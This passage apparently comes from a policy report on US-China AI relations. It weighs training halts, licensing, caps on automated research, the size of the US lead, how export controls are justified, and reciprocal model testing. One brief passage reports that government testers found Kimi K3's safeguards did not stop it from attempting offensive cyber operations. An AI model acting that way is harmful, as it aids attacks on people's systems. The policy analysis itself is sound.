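But one can argue that domestic rules are better evidence than any gesture toward China. A government that makes a concession for Beijing's benefit wants something in return, so Beijing has to consider whether the concession is a trick. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its members were presumably not trying to influence China, so they had no reason to exaggerate their fears to it.

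The Cold War partly supports this argument. Gorbachev's reforms at home helped change Reagan's mind before the Soviet troop cuts did. But American leaders had long blamed Soviet hostility on the Soviet political system, so reforming that system directly addressed their fear. An American law on incident reports doesn't directly address China's fear of being held back. Nixon renounced biological weapons mainly for domestic and practical reasons too, and the Soviet military apparently didn't believe him.

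The argument best supports the narrower claim that American fears about AI are genuine. Legislators imposed rules on their own country's companies over the objections of the White House. Even if the rules are light, it is hard to dismiss these legislators' warnings as a cover story, which is how some Chinese critics treat the talk of danger.

Limits on American developers may also last longer as domestic safety laws than as concessions to China. Yoder doubts that voters would punish a president for withdrawing a concession to an adversary, but they might well punish one for repealing a law they believe protects them. But these voters would probably not object if Congress kept the law and also tightened the chip controls.

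## What would stronger binding limits cost, and would Beijing believe them?

Shortly before the AI talks planned for September 2026, Chinese state television published a post that many observers took to be Beijing's conditions. According to the post, if the United States wanted to talk about rules, it first had to prove that the rules were "equally effective against its own companies", for instance by publishing them and letting third parties audit the companies. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the post and argues that Washington has already met most of this demand.

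The think tank points to what it calls a secret, de facto federal licensing system. On 2 June Trump ordered a voluntary testing programme for powerful new models. Washington also used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt. This system is a weak signal that Washington is not trying to contain China. A government bent on containment would be unlikely to delay American models and exempt Chinese ones, but the exemption followed heavy pressure from American technology companies, and export controls on a model also keep it from Chinese users. Because the rules are secret, Beijing also cannot check what they require. A stronger signal would be a public limit that slowed American developers enough to hurt a government that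 wants to stay ahead.

### Four designs

Congress could forbid developers to release a frontier model until government testers had examined it. The closest existing measure is Trump's June order, which is voluntary. It gives testers thirty days, down from ninety in an earlier draft (Sheehan 2026, *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). Chinese officials could read a testing law, see when models came out, and study the test results if Washington published them. Only Congress could repeal the requirement, but the testing agency could weaken it by making the tests easier.

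Mandatory testing would be only slightly harder on a government trying to stay ahead of China than on one that was not. While a finished model waits for approval, its developer can still use it internally to build the next one. The government's companies would lose some early sales but very little speed, and the government would see their new models early.

A training licence would apply earlier, requiring developers to get permission before any training run above a set amount of computing power. The threshold in the state laws only triggers duties to disclose. A refusal could stop a run altogether, so licensing could slow American developers a lot. Its effect would depend on the officials who issued the licences, because a government trying to contain China could pass the law and then approve every American application. Beijing would learn more from the refusals than from the law, but it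 could count them only if Washington published its decisions. A president could also relax the policy without repealing the law, by telling the agency to approve more applications. A fixed statutory ceiling on the size of training runs would leave less discretion.

A licence could itself be used to contain China if it covered everyone who trains on American chips. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service. A law requiring a licence for such training runs would restrict Moonshot at least as much as OpenAI. To reassure Beijing, the requirement would have to apply only to US developers.

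A cap on automated AI research would limit how much developers may use AI systems to design, run and interpret the experiments that lead to the next model. Fist and Khan's team at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, prefers a threshold to a permanent cap. Developers would move staff and computing power into safety research, defences against AI-driven attacks and the wider use of existing models once automated research seemed likely to cause severe harm. The team says governments should prepare for such a shift, but doesn't claim that the present situation justifies one.

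This cap would probably hurt a government trying to contain China more than the other designs would, because automated research is a likely way to turn a lead of months into one of years. It is also the hardest to observe, because outsiders who find a data centre still can't see what its chips are doing. Fist and colleagues describe several possible checks, such as re-running a small sample of a data centre's computations or using its power consumption to infer the kind of work its chips are doing. None of these techniques is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. Until the techniques mature, a president could quietly stop enforcing the cap, and Chinese officials would have to allow for that.

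A law could also order a developer to stop training whenever one of its models failed a specified test. Fist and colleagues' examples of what might count as failure include an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption scheme. Until a model fails, the law barely slows the developer. If there is a 10% chance each year of a three-month halt, the expected loss is about nine days of training a year. A government trying to contain China might accept that, particularly if it could choose the test. The law would become persuasive if a model failed and the halt held while Chinese developers kept training.

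China could read the published threshold and would probably notice if a leading company stopped releasing models, but it could not tell whether another company had failed the test and kept quiet. Whoever ran the test could also undo the policy by passing a model that should have failed, so the policy would need testers whom neither the developer nor the White House could dismiss.

### How long would a limit last?

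One part of President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry, to make developers report on their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In September 2024 the Biden administration had proposed a regulation that would have made the reporting a standing duty, but it never finalized the regulation. A completed regulation would have taken longer to remove. AEI, a conservative think tank, expected that agencies would need months of administrative work to roll back the AI rules they had made under Biden.

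In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the revised policy, the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Biden's order ended because of an election, which is the simplest form of the type shift problem, but Anthropic dropped its promise without any change of leadership. The two cases suggest that an American limit would be most at risk after a change of president or when China was catching up, and that keeping the limit while China was catching up would be the best evidence of good faith.

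A statute would be harder to undo than either. Both houses of Congress must pass a repeal and the president must sign it, or two thirds of each house must vote to override a veto. A hostile administration could still weaken the law by failing to enforce it or leaving the responsible agency without staff.

A treaty is in one respect easier to undo than a statute, because presidents have left treaties on their own authority. This is so even though two thirds of the Senate must consent to a treaty, which makes it harder to enact. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice and then took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without a vote in Congress. Beijing would at least get a public warning of a withdrawal. The most durable arrangement would be a treaty together with a statute that put it into effect at home. A president who left the treaty would then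 still have to persuade Congress to release American companies from the limit.

### How much of the lead would a halt use up?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many standard tests into one index of a model's capability. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed model (one whose developer keeps its parameters private). Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and another of its estimates is 15.

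If American developers stopped for three months and Chinese developers did not, the Americans would use up three quarters of a four-month lead. They would forgo about 3.5 index points, less than half of the 8-point gap. A two-week pause would use up about an eighth of the lead in time and forgo roughly half a point.

At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points represents nearly seven months of progress. The four-month estimate is shorter because it comes from a lenient comparison. Epoch treats an open model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months.

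Open-weight models are also only a stand-in for Chinese ones, since OpenAI and Google have released open models and Alibaba keeps some of its best ones closed. In early 2026 using this stand-in made little difference, since Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1. Epoch AI warns that the lag also looks smaller than it is, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. When Epoch compared the two countries directly, Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

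Most newer figures also exceed four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning in September 2026, and six to seven months on cyber skills in October. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, found a gap of four to seven months on cyber skills, down from six to ten.

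Observers disagree about how far Kimi K3, released in July, narrowed the gap between Chinese and American AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). According to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that the gap had shrunk to a couple of weeks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months or more, with six as his best guess.

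Government testers also found a substantial gap. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The tests covered only cyber skills, where the American lead may be unusually large. A lead of six to eight months fits most of the evidence, but a government planning a halt could not rule out a much smaller one.

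| Estimate of the US lead | Used up by a two-week pause | Used up by a three-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (Fedasiuk, on Kimi K3) | All of it | All of it, and China moves about eleven weeks ahead |
| Four months (Epoch AI, open-weight models) | About 12% | 75% |
| Seven months (Epoch AI, US and China compared directly) | About 7% | 43% |
| Eight months (CAISI, on DeepSeek V4) | About 6% | 38% |

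These shares assume that a halt has no effect on Chinese progress and that American developers never make up the lost time. Both assumptions probably exaggerate the loss. During a halt, American developers could install chips and prepare data for the next run. Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that stopping unauthorised distillation would add about seven months to the US lead. If Chinese developers rely that heavily on copying American models, they would also slow down once they had no new models to copy.

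Fist and colleagues also want tighter chip controls, and think that all their measures together could extend the lead to over two years. A three-month halt would then use up at most an eighth of the lead. Washington could accept such a halt much more easily, but Beijing would see that the United States could do so only because it had first set China back.

### Money and votes

During a halt to training, developers could keep selling their existing models and use the idle chips to serve more customers. Their revenue would fall later, as buyers compared ageing American models with newer Chinese ones. Axios reported that Kimi K3 placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general ranking of text models and cost 40% less, so some buyers already have a reason to switch.

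Chips also lose value while idle. If they stay useful for five years, a three-month halt wastes about 5% of what they cost. Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025, by Chan's figures. Even if all of that had gone on chips that sat idle for those three months, the loss would be about $4 billion. A change in investors' expectations could be more expensive. Sheehan recalls that US technology stocks lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value after DeepSeek released its V3 model, because investors doubted the American lead. A law that deliberately reduced the lead might cause a similar fall, and companies would then find it harder to raise money for new data centres.

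The companies and their investors would bear most of these losses, but politicians who backed the limits would take a political risk. Trump called off the first version of his testing order hours before the ceremony, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called a "decisive lead" essential, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. A member of Congress who voted for a ceiling on training would have to expect to be accused of giving up that lead at the next election.

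Limits also have domestic support. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to support international efforts to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. In a Gallup poll that Fist and colleagues cite, a large majority of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. Public hostility to AI makes a limit easier to pass, but also easier for Beijing to dismiss as domestic politics.

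### What China's own rules suggest

Washington's main objection to binding limits is that regulated companies fall behind. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment replies that China largely caught up with the United States over four years when it had the world's most burdensome AI rules. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires developers to register and test a model before releasing it to the public. They ask the model thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, and it must answer at least 90% of them "correctly".

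The rules caused delays at first. Some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. The best Chinese models were already far behind American models when the regulation took effect, and the gap looked likely to grow. But by early 2025, Chinese developers were competing with American ones. Sheehan credits China's researchers and large technology companies. He adds that regulators wrote narrow rules quickly and got better at enforcing them, but he does not claim that regulation helped the developers.

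The Chinese case is good evidence that pre-release testing need not cripple an industry. It is weaker evidence about the stricter designs, because the rules Sheehan describes mostly concern the content models may produce for the public, not the size of training runs or how much research a company may automate. Also, no one can observe how fast Chinese developers would have moved without the rules.

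Sheehan's finding also weakens the case for mandatory testing as a costly signal. If testing hardly slows developers down, a government that wants to contain China can require it without giving up much. Chinese officials have watched their own companies pass tougher checks and still catch up, so they are unlikely to see mandatory testing in the United States as much of a sacrifice.

### Should a limit depend on China's response?

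Congress could impose a limit regardless of what China does, or it could write one that lapses unless China adopts a similar limit. Suppose the American lead is seven months and the law holds US developers to half speed. If China never follows, an unconditional limit shrinks the lead by six months in its first year, while a limit that lapses after three months shrinks it by only six weeks. If China adopts a similar limit at the three-month mark, the lead holds at five and a half months.

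A government that wanted to contain China could tolerate either outcome of the conditional offer. If China refuses, Washington has lost six weeks and can blame Beijing. If China accepts, it has agreed to slow down while it is behind, which is what the *Global Times* accused Amodei of wanting.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Beijing again starts by seeing a 30% chance that Washington is sincere. If a sincere government would pass the conditional limit with probability 0.4, and one seeking to contain China would pass it with probability 0.2, then passing it raises Beijing's estimate to 46%. If the probabilities for the unconditional limit are 0.1 and 0.01, passing it raises the estimate to 81%. The unconditional limit is much better evidence, but even a sincere government would fail to pass it nine times out of ten.

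Supporters of unconditional limits can argue that waiting for China means waiting indefinitely. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably out of reach for now. He wants each country to reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, "regardless of what the other does". An unconditional limit also meets the demand from Chinese state television that Washington start with its own companies, and it suits the diplomats Xiao described, who see trust as a precondition for cooperation. It might also reduce a danger that Beijing takes seriously. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders probably worry less about their own developers than about an American one rushing out a model it can't control.

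The case for conditions is that a one-sided limit could make AI more dangerous. If the United States held its developers back long enough, the most capable models would come from companies that the limit did not bind. When the British and American testers asked Kimi K3 to carry out offensive cyber operations, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Fist and colleagues therefore want any intervention to avoid putting more cautious developers and countries at a disadvantage. Conditions also address Bessent's concern, because American developers would stay under the limit only if China slowed down too, and they give Beijing a reason to reciprocate. A limit with an announced expiry date may even damage trust less than one that Congress promised to keep and then repealed in a panic when the next Chinese model caught up.

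But under a conditional limit, somebody has to decide whether China has reciprocated. Verification technology is immature, so a government that wanted to contain China could always claim that China was cheating and let the limit lapse. An unconditional first stage would partly avoid this problem. Congress could order, say, a six-week halt to the largest training runs regardless of what China did, and make any extension depend on a Chinese response. The halt would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. It is hard to predict whether that would impress Beijing, since some Chinese companies have waited longer than six weeks for permission to release a chatbot.

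## What would change if export controls were not justified by AI safety?

A president can change the rules on chip exports without asking Congress or the companies. Cai Cuihong objects to the use of AI security as an "all-purpose justification," and a president could easily respond by keeping the chip controls but no longer presenting them as a safety measure. But US officials have seldom presented them that way, so the official rules contain very little safety language to remove.

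### The reasons in the rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules and gives its reasons at the start of each one. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, restates the purpose of the first broad controls on AI chips, which BIS issued in October 2022. BIS wanted to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from modelling advanced weapons and developing advanced AI. It expected them to use AI for military planning, electronic warfare and autonomous systems, and to monitor citizens "without regard for human rights".

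In October 2023 BIS changed the technical limits and extended the controls to more countries, and to companies based in China that buy chips elsewhere. It gave much the same reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023): weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons, surveillance and China's military goals.

BIS came closest to an AI safety argument in the Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, days before Biden left office. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. BIS warned that AI could help people without special training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks, both of which Amodei would call misuse. BIS also quoted a memorandum in which Biden had warned that harm "could occur even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked protections.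 But the rule's export conditions were mainly meant to prevent theft and smuggling, and BIS added that national security required the US to keep its lead in the AI industry.

American chipmakers doubted the stated reasons too. BIS had written that the rule would address "only the starkest risks" at the frontier of AI. The Semiconductor Industry Association called this "simply incorrect" because the rule also covered mainstream computing products, regardless of their use (SIA, 2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

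The Trump administration's own rules are more openly about competition. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, BIS gave its reasons as "technological superiority" and US leadership in AI. It wrote that some conditions of sale were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". In November 2026 BIS restricted the renting of chips abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes its aim of making it harder for companies in hostile countries to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI.)

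| Rule | Military use | Weapons of mass destruction | Human rights | US technological lead | Harm from AI without malicious intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a main reason | Not a main reason |
| October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a main reason | Not a main reason |
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Briefly |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Only as a condition of sale | Only as a condition of sale | No | Yes | No |
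| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Under "national security" | Under "national security" | Not in its stated aim | Yes | Not in its stated aim |

"National security" also has a broad legal meaning. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for all these rules, national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in science and technology. A Chinese official who suspects that the term partly means staying ahead is therefore right about American law.

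### Who makes the safety argument?

The safety argument for chip controls comes mainly from companies and advocates, and even they often talk about strategic advantage when they address the government. Anthropic argued in a 2025 comment that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage", and that controls would have the most leverage if Washington acted at once. Chhabra told senators that the Biden administration had not done enough to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI". According to Brussels Report, Amodei stressed the American lead in making chips and the "incredible national security implications" of AI models when he criticised the H200 decision at the World Economic Forum. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, treats the controls as a source of competitive advantage and credits them with helping to push Chinese chips further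 behind.

Some advocates do want safety work to guide the controls. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* urged the White House to place a technical team in the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to forecast AI threats and "proactively shape control policy". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent* describes a proposal to tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability" because China is racing toward superintelligence. Amodei's September essay, which paired chip controls with a slowdown, is another example.

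The US government cannot order people like Amodei to stop justifying export controls on safety grounds. Chinese commentators who already treat his blog posts as US policy would probably keep doing so even if the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped mentioning safety.

They also have some grounds to doubt that the official reasons are the real ones. Brookings cites the historian Chris Miller, who thinks Washington imposed the 2022 controls mainly because the National Security Council had decided that better chips would speed up AI development. Many experts then believed that AI would keep improving if developers used more data and computing power. Miller's account is consistent with what BIS wrote, which did mention foreign militaries having advanced AI. But if he is right, officials were thinking about China's overall progress in AI when they wrote about its armed forces.

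### The November 2026 rule

Before November, a company based in China could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but it could apparently rent time on them in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress had forecast that these rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

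The new rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives companies based in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates a chip's total by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips both score 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of them exceed the limit, as do 334 of the newer B200 chips.

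This is not much computing power by frontier AI standards. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ calculations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips abroad for small experiments without triggering the licence requirement, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. They cannot easily avoid the limit by dividing the work between sites, because BIS counts linked data centres as one.

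The exporter also has to find out who its customer's customers are. If a data centre refuses to tell it, BIS presumes the exporter knows about the Chinese users. Data centres that already serve such users have 90 days to get a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, whoever the end user is, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States. BIS considers these five countries likely smuggling routes. BIS also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, in which it had come closest to citing AI accidents. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rescission includes the rule's controls on model weights.

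The new controls do not cover data centres inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May that if Washington restricted only foreign rentals, Chinese companies would be tempted to rent from American data centres instead. The controls also exempt computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. BIS may have exceeded its powers by issuing the controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The House passed that bill in January, but it has not become law.

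The exemption for recommendation systems makes it fairly clear that the rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from training frontier models on American chips, whether or not the developers have military ties. BIS will let a large Chinese shopping site rent thousands of these chips.

### China's response

On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and said it had "generalized the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The ministry promised countermeasures if the US persisted. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the new US rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" the same day, Global Times reported in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Chen Hong, a professor at East China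 Normal University, told the newspaper that domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" were driving a policy of technological containment.

Chen had some evidence for the power struggles. BIS (2026) announced, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang. Huang, the chip industry's best-known opponent of the controls, had resigned as head of Nvidia the week before.

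Neither ministry accused Washington of using AI safety as a pretext. That is what one would expect if Chinese officials sincerely object to that pretext and Washington doesn't use it. But Chinese officials had other reasons to be angry. According to The Business Times, the two governments had a tacit understanding that Washington would impose no new technology restrictions as long as China supplied critical minerals. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told the newspaper that export controls upset Beijing more than anything else except perhaps Taiwan.

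Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, despite the dispute. Trump said that the two countries were "never going to have a problem" while he and Xi were in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). So the response was harshly worded but did not interrupt diplomacy, at least at first.

### How much would different words prove?

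Washington has tried softening its language without changing the policy. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. After China protested, the department changed the press release to alert companies to the risks of using them. China's Commerce Ministry noted the new wording but said the "discriminatory and market-distorting nature" of the guidance was unchanged, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). The wording had nothing to do with AI safety, but the episode suggests that Beijing notices such changes and gives Washington little credit for them.

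Beijing would also be right to give little credit for a change of wording. A government that wants to contain China can stop mentioning safety and still block the same chips, because military use and technological leadership are sufficient legal grounds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sincere government would drop the safety language with probability 0.5 and one seeking containment with probability 0.45. If Washington dropped it, Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington is sincere would rise from 30% to 32%.

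The new language might not last. BIS can issue export rules without advance notice or public comment, so it could cite safety as a reason again in its next rule.

### Costlier ways to separate the two

A written ban would be slightly more convincing. Congress or the president could forbid BIS from citing AI risk as a reason for refusing a licence. A statute would last longer than an order, but under either, BIS could still refuse any sale on other grounds. The ban would also be hard to define. When BIS warns that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it describes both a weapon of mass destruction and an AI risk. A broad ban would stop officials from mentioning a danger that worries both governments, while a ban limited to accidents would remove only a sentence or two from the Diffusion Rule.

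BIS could also exempt safety research, giving Chinese universities and companies easier access to chips for work such as testing models for dangerous abilities. It has already written an exemption based on use, for commercial recommendation systems. To qualify, a tool must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank or suggest content, and somebody must file a report with BIS. An exemption for safety research would mostly help with large experiments, since small ones fit under the 12-million limit.

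Safety research is harder to separate from other work than shopping recommendations are. A developer that makes its model more reliable also improves its product, and it could use the same chips at night to train its next model. A government trying to contain China would mind these side benefits more than one sincerely concerned about safety, so granting the exemption for safety research would be some evidence of sincerity. It would be very weak evidence, however, if BIS kept the side benefits small by approving only a few hundred chips at a time.

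Washington could also keep safety officials out of decisions about chips, which is the opposite of what the Institute for Progress recommended. CAISI, which tests Chinese models, belongs to the same department as BIS. A Chinese developer that told CAISI about a dangerous flaw might reasonably fear that BIS would use the information against it. A legal ban on passing such information to export officials would address that fear. The ban would be a real loss to a government that wanted safety talks mainly for intelligence.

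But China could not easily see whether American officials were obeying such a ban. Officials could also evade it, since a barrier inside the Commerce Department would not have affected the Treasury and the National Security Council, which wrote the November rule. CAISI also publishes some of its results, including its assessments of DeepSeek and Kimi K3, so export officials could read those despite the ban.

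| Step | What would a containing government lose? | Could Beijing check it? | How easily could Washington reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave safety out of future rules | Almost nothing | Yes | In its next rule |
| Ban BIS from citing safety | Little | Yes | Slowly, if the ban is a statute |
| Exempt safety research | Some control over computing power | Yes, from the licences granted | By changing the rule |
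| Keep safety officials out of chip decisions | A source of information | Hardly | Quietly |
| Ease a control | Part of the US lead, depending on the chip | Yes, once the chips arrive | By changing the rule |

### The H200 test

The US has already eased one control on a fairly large scale. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to sell the H200 to China, but under a new rule it considers applications case by case. Exports of a given chip to China cannot exceed half the number American customers have bought, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment. The seller must show that the exports will not delay American orders. Pillsbury, a law firm, adds that applicants must confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use.

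Washington reportedly approved roughly 750,000 H200s, which would have provided as much processing power as about 330,000 B200s. But each H200 has only 44% of a B200's processing power, and Blackwell chips, the B200's generation, stayed off limits, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies from accessing export-controlled American* notes. Chinese companies seem to have bought few H200s, because Beijing preferred to develop its own industry and disliked the terms of sale.

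The easing probably involved some sacrifice for anyone who wanted to keep China behind. Amodei, who wants to widen the American lead, called it "crazy". But a government trying to contain China could still choose to sell it a second-best chip, to earn money and keep Chinese developers dependent on an American supplier. In the rule, BIS presented even a concession as a way of preserving American superiority, which made this interpretation more plausible.

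H200 sales were also ambiguous evidence of how seriously Washington takes AI risk. Brookings argues that looser controls may be sensible if superintelligence is not close. A government that holds this view gives up little by selling chips, but it has less reason to want a slowdown. By easing the controls, Washington might persuade Beijing both that it doesn't want to contain China and that it isn't very worried about AI. A very worried government might refuse to sell advanced chips to any developer whose safeguards it distrusted, so Beijing should not treat every refusal as proof that Washington wants to contain China.

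The easing was also not very durable. Ten months after allowing the sales, Washington restricted access to rented chips. A second concession was temporary from the start. In November 2025, BIS (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended its controls to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. It later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (Policy Risk, *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*, 2025), the day the trade truce expires. Because the suspension ends with the truce, Beijing can infer from it what Washington will trade for Chinese minerals, but not whether Washington wants to contain China.

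The H200 episode shows that a concession that on paper allows hundreds of thousands of chip sales can fail to impress a government that expects the supply to stop. It does not rule out that some other easing could work, because Washington offered an older chip on awkward terms and never described the offer as reassurance. To be more convincing, Washington would have to guarantee supply for several years or sell a chip closer to its best. Either step would strengthen Chinese AI in ways that many sincere American officials would also oppose.

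### The case for separation

The strongest reason to separate safety from export controls is to protect cooperation on safety. Liu Chong wants the United States and China to agree on which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident. If Washington treated such incidents as grounds for withholding chips, a Chinese developer that reported one would strengthen the case for denying it chips. Developers would then have good reason not to report incidents, and Chinese officials would have good reason to keep the shared definition narrow.

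Washington also has a serious military argument for export controls that doesn't depend on AI safety. FDD (2026), a think tank that favours tight controls, cites a New York Times report that the Chinese military had tried to buy advanced Nvidia chips before and after the US restricted them. The military reportedly wanted them for units that develop nuclear weapons, conduct cyberattacks and design war games.

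However, the military argument only partly fits the November rule, which covers every company based in China. According to the Carnegie Endowment, supporters of controls on rented chips respond that any route to advanced computing power is a security risk because AI is increasingly central to war and intelligence. Beijing sees this reasoning as the overstretched idea of national security that Xi objected to. Dropping the safety justification would address part of Cai's complaint but not Xi's.

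Justifying export controls on grounds other than AI safety may not even protect the talks, because Beijing can link the two subjects whether or not Washington does. Washington did not present the November rule as a safety measure, yet The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the chip dispute might affect the two governments' first AI safety dialogue.

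### The case against

If American officials don't mention safety, their remaining reasons for export controls sound more like containment. John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as protecting America's leadership in the race for superintelligence. Chinese officials who hear only this kind of argument have no reason to think Washington would accept anything less than a permanent lead.

A safety rationale at least implies that the controls could end. If Washington withholds chips because it thinks Chinese developers are careless, it can say which safeguards would change its mind, but it has no reason ever to stop if its aim is to stay ahead. The Diffusion Rule made a conditional offer like this to friendlier countries. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governments that aligned their export controls,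 clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States could double their chip allowance to as many as 100,000 advanced chips. A similar offer to China would give it a way out of the controls, but would also mean trading chips for safeguards, which Matt Sheehan warns against.

Dropping the safety justification could also be dishonest, because some supporters of the controls believe that a lead in chips gives more time for work on safety. An official who believed this but spoke only about the Chinese military would be concealing one of the real reasons for the controls. The concealment probably wouldn't work, since Amodei and others have made the argument in public, and Chinese officials who noticed the omission would become more suspicious.

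Officials would be more honest if they gave all their reasons for the controls and promised not to use what they learn in safety talks when they decide on licences. This approach would protect a Chinese developer that reported an incident, without requiring anyone to hide their reasons. It would do little to ease the broader suspicion that Western proposals are meant to contain China, because a government with that aim could also claim to want a lead for the sake of safety.

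The claim that export controls serve AI safety would be easier to believe if Washington used its lead for safety. If the controls are meant to buy time, the United States should at some point slow its own developers and accept a smaller lead. It could commit to this in advance, for example by requiring a halt of several weeks once the American lead passed a published figure. A government that only wanted to stay ahead would give up much more by making this commitment than one that wanted time for safety work. Trump has so far kept the controls and rejected a slowdown.

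## What would reciprocal access to models for evaluation involve?

American and British government testers regularly examine Chinese AI models. They don't need permission because Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the strongest American models, which their owners keep closed. Under reciprocal access, each side would let the other test its models on agreed terms. This could give China the equal standing that Cai Cuihong asks for, and unlike a halt to training, it would not slow American developers. How much Beijing could infer about American intentions would depend on how much access Washington granted.

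### Five levels of access

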